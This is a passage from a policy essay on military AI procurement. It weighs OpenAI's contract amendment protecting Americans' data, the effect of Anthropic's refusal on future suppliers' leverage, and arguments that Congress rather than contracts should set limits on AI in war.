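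Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the department was evidently less rigid than its public demand for a pure "all lawful use" contract suggested.

The amendment is a real but small gain. It covers only OpenAI, and neither xAI nor Google is known to have won anything as specific. Its effect depends on how the department interprets "intentionally" and on OpenAI's willingness to enforce it. A later agreement with the intelligence agencies could also drop it.

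The evidence to November 2026 suggests that the refusal had little visible effect on how the military fights, slightly improved the written protection for Americans' data in OpenAI's contract, and probably left the next supplier that wants to refuse with less leverage. The loss of leverage is likely to outlast OpenAI's clause because it affects every future negotiation. It would matter much less if Congress set the limits itself. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) calls the current approach "regulation by contract" and considers it profoundly inadequate, and Rosen argues that contracts can't replace rules able to keep up with AI in war. If lawmakers adopt the Senate's weapons provisions and add a ban on analyzing Americans' purchased records, the publicity Anthropic brought to these questions could protect more people than its contract did.
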